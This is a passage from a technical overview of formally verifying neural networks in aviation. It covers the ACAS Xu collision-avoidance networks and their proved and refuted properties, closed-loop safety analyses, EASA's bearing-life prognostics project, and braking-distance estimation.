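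If the outputs are identical, the trained model doesn't need extra accuracy to allow for deviations, and no decision can change. A deviation of 0.02, however, could switch the small network's alarm on or off wherever its output is within 0.02 of the threshold.

Reproducing outputs exactly takes a lot of effort, however, because so many components affect the result. Valot and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gabreau, Teulieres and others that reached this conclusion about bit-accurate replication for ACAS Xu. The requirement can also make the program slower. If the training framework added 784 products in one order, the target computer cannot add them in a different order to split the work among parallel units, and it cannot use a faster convolution algorithm that rounds differently. Smaller number formats are usually ruled out too. Getting the same output on every run is not enough, because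 a program can repeat the same wrong answer. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) makes this distinction for software that optimizes networks for graphics processors.

If the deviation is bounded, engineers can choose a different processor, a faster algorithm or 16-bit numbers without repeating the accuracy tests against true values. Allowing a bounded deviation is clearly the better choice for the two helicopter models if only average accuracy matters. The deviation in the 32-bit programs was less than a ten-thousandth of the published error limit, so removing it would have almost no effect on performance, even though it would take a great deal of work.

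The training framework does not need to be the reference for a proved property, because a proof with a margin can start from the mathematical function in the MLMD. Developers who want identical outputs can choose a reference that is easier to reproduce than PyTorch. They could run the trained weights in a simple verified program, such as the one SONNX is developing, repeat the accuracy tests there, and require the aircraft computer to match its outputs. Integer arithmetic would make this easier still, because its results do not depend on the order of additions.

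## What did verification establish for aircraft systems?

Verifiers have proved properties of neural networks for collision avoidance, maintenance and landing. These networks are research prototypes, and there is no record of an aviation authority certifying any of them for flight. Researchers have studied the ACAS Xu networks most closely, and have also tested whether networks with proved properties prevent collisions.

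### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu helps a drone avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The original system looks up its advice in a table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with partly random results. They then used dynamic programming, which works backward from the possible outcomes, to score every advisory in every situation. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

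*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores change little makes it 180 times smaller, leaving 120 million situations with five scores each. These 600 million numbers still need over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. A version below 120 megabytes would fit on older aircraft computers, avoiding the slow and expensive process of certifying new hardware.

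Decision trees did not compress the table well enough, since trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with its advice in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but with ordinary training, small errors could reverse the order of the two best advisories, whose scores are often nearly equal. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. In one comparison, this raised the network's agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

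To make each calculation faster, the researchers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. In simulated encounters, the earlier single network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between table entries.

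### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. The advisory with the lowest score is the best one. Three of the properties are:

- **Property 3.** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly toward the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. "Clear of conflict" must not have the best score.
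- **Property 7.** The aircraft have 100 seconds until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The network must never advise a strong turn, whatever the other five inputs are.
- **Property 8.** The aircraft again have 100 seconds, but the previous advisory was "weak left". The intruder is behind the drone to the right, on nearly the same heading, and both fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The network must advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

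Some properties apply to many of the 45 networks, so there were 171 queries in total:

| Property | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Time for finished queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 days |
| 2: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory in such cases | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
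| 3: no "clear of conflict" when the aircraft meet head-on | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 4: no "clear of conflict" behind a slower aircraft | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 hours |
| 7: no strong turn with 100 seconds to spare | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in one region each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 days |

Reluplex proved 130 of the queries, refuted 36 and left 5 unfinished. The finished queries took about ten days of running time. In the 2026 competition, three tools each solved the whole ACAS Xu benchmark within the six-hour limit that Ladner and colleagues set for each benchmark. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

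The two refuted properties had different consequences. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. Property 2 failed for 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the error was in the specification. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

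### Using the table as an exact reference

For most learned components, nobody can write down the right output for every input. ACAS Xu is an exception because the table gives the required advice at every grid point. Pagetti (2022), in slides from a certification working group, calls this the simplest situation, one with a "golden truth". The table also has official standing. RTCA (2021) records that its collision-avoidance committee had reviewed the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386/ED-275, and was preparing it for publication.

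Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used this reference to design a hybrid system that uses a neural network where it agrees with the table and a stored extract of the table everywhere else. They argue that the ten properties cannot support certification because they were not derived from the standard.

They trained their own networks on the whole table because the goal was to memorize it. Engineers normally hold back some data to detect overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general rule.

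To compare a network with the table between grid points, researchers divided the input space into boxes with grid points as corners. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can output there also appears in the table at one of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so a network that passes there must output that advisory. In the other boxes, it may output any of the corners' advisories.

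DeepPoly, which computes bounds, checked most of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another complete verifier then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, depending on the network. In flight, a small program would check whether the current situation was in a box that had failed, and use the table if it was. The failed boxes took less than a megabyte to store for each of the three network designs.

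The test covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. These limits reduced the analysis to 304,000 boxes, whereas covering all speeds would take about 37 million. Damour and colleagues say these speeds are usually the worst case, but because there are exceptions, a complete system would need the larger analysis.

They also wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops such arguments further for the standard that became ED-324. This work was meant to show how an applicant might seek certification, and did not lead to a certified system. Pagetti (2023) still lists the hybrid design as a research topic, and reports a reduction in memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

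### Proved properties and unsafe flights

All ten original properties concern a single run of a network, so a network can satisfy them without preventing a collision. In property 3, for example, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, which is too soon for a turn to prevent a collision.

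In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system faces worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Their method works backward from the collisions:

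1. Start with every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Divide these states into 1,267,200 small sets by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were level or closing vertically.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep only the states where the networks output the advisory that leads to the collision.
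4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no collision can be traced back to a starting state, the system is safe with rounded inputs. Otherwise, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding to see whether the original networks fail too. The method only has to run the networks, so their size and architecture hardly matter.

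Verification usually found a real failure in under a minute. In the most worrying one, the drone flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. They are at the same altitude and start 61,462 feet apart. If both flew straight on, they would miss each other by about 4,300 feet. But when the distance falls to about 54,500 feet, the collision-avoidance networks output "weak right", and they keep the drone turning right for almost a minute. It turns nearly 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

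Another failure involves how the inputs represent angles. The direction to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder directly behind the drone moves slightly, this value can jump from one end of the range to the other. At that moment the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right", and the two aircraft nearly collide a few seconds later. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. A proof of local robustness would not detect the problem, because the two inputs are almost the same physically but far apart numerically.

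Random simulation is a poor way to find such failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically, and only about seven were unsafe. The drone flew at no more than 343 feet per second in all of these, while the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second. The original evaluation of the networks used far fewer encounters, 1.5 million. A system can reduce the total number of collisions in such a test and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

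Bak and Tran also proved safety in a limited case. When they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs was safe in all 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. The proof does not cover the original networks, but a manufacturer could build the rounding step into the aircraft. The networks would then behave like a large table, which Bak and Tran suggest could make certification easier.

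Their results do not show that compressing the table caused the failures, because they do not include the table's advice for the same encounters. If the table would have given the same advice, the hybrid design would reproduce the fault. Checking a network against the table is therefore enough only if the table is safe.

### Proofs for unlimited time

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a mathematical proof of which actions are safe instead of from a table. It can prove that a system stays safe indefinitely, although the verifier only analyzes single runs of the network.

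Suppose, for example, that a car is closing in on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so a state is safe if the gap is larger than that. With a gap of 25 metres, the car may coast for one second, because 15 metres will be left. With a gap of 18 metres, coasting for one second would leave only 8, so it has to brake.

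Every permitted action leads from one safe state to another. A controller that starts in a safe state and takes only permitted actions will therefore never cause a crash, however long the journey. Verification must still prove that the network outputs a permitted action in every safe state, which is a property of a single run of the network.

The property is hard to check with ordinary verifiers because braking distance depends on the square of speed, and most of these tools accept only linear constraints. A second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into queries that a standard verifier can handle. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the exact formula. In the aircraft case below, simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic produced about 19,000.

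Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to networks for a vertical version of the collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The safe states and permitted actions came from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which proved when ACAS X advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions. According to Teuber and colleagues, that line of work also showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. This is a good reason not to assume a table is safe just because its designers optimized it.

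There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues analyzed eight networks for intruders in level flight:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | 0 |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

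In one unsafe case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Because Mosaic lists every unsafe region, developers could use the results to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice, so they do not show that either network always warns the pilot when it should. They also cover only intruders that fly level. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples even for these two networks. None of the eight networks was certified for flight.

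### Predicting the remaining life of a bearing

In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. They published their report in April 2023. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error would not directly affect the control of the aircraft, but an estimate that is too long could leave a worn part in service.

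*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) analyses a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at many positions in its input. The network estimates the bearing's life from indicators of its condition over a window of time. Its requirements include stability, meaning that small changes in the input should have only a small effect on the estimate, and monotonicity, which might mean, for example, that stronger signs of wear must not lengthen the estimated life.

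Such requirements compare two inputs, either of which could be anything in the network's input range, so they are much harder to verify than ordinary properties. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each general requirement with a set of local properties, one at each point of the test data. The network's output at a test point is a known number, so a standard verifier can check these properties. If the output is 200 hours, for example, a local property could require every input with somewhat stronger signs of wear to give an estimate of at most 200 hours.

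Kirov and colleagues first try to prove the property with a fast method based on bounds, then search for counterexamples by simulation. The results cover neighbourhoods of the test points but not the spaces between them. They left it to future work to calculate how far these local results support the general requirements.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its main certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger models. The report recommends no specific method or tool. Cofer, presenting the project for Collins, goes further and calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" with these objectives. ForMuLA demonstrated how such evidence could be produced, but it did not certify the estimator. EASA's MLEAP project, which had begun in May 2022, drew on ForMuLA's results and, according to EASA,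 chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases.

### Estimating braking distance

Airbus has explored using a neural network to estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. The network would replace a slower reference calculation, and a warning system could compare its estimate with the length of the runway. An estimate that is too long may lead the crew to abandon a safe landing, while one that is too short may lead them to land on a runway where they cannot stop in time. So a suitable safety property is that the network never gives a shorter distance than the reference calculation.

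A verifier cannot easily compare the network with the reference calculation directly, because the calculation may be a complicated program. The comparison is simpler if each input always changes the true distance in a known direction. For example, if the distance always increases with weight and speed, then within a small box of weights and speeds it is longest at the corner where both are highest. If the reference calculation gives 1,480 metres at that corner and a verifier proves that the network outputs at least 1,490 metres throughout the box, the network cannot underestimate the distance anywhere in the box.

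This guarantee makes the network less accurate. If the true distance at the opposite corner is 1,430 metres, the network must overestimate it by at least 60 metres. Smaller boxes reduce this overestimate but require more proofs. With six inputs, dividing each range into ten parts gives a million boxes.

Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* explains its analysis using a toy network with 12 ReLUs and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope. The property is that the network recommends landing on a runway of length 2,500 for every input in a box, so its estimated distance must always be below 2,500.

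Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 5,586 on the distance, so it cannot prove the property. As in the small network, the bound combines values that cannot occur together. Urban therefore uses symbolic bounds, which track how the values are related.

The toy network shows how the proof works but is not an aircraft component, and the work on braking distance has not produced a network certified for flight. A manufacturer would also have to validate the reference calculation. If that calculation underestimated the braking distance on a wet runway, a network could satisfy the safety property and still recommend a landing that ends in an overrun.
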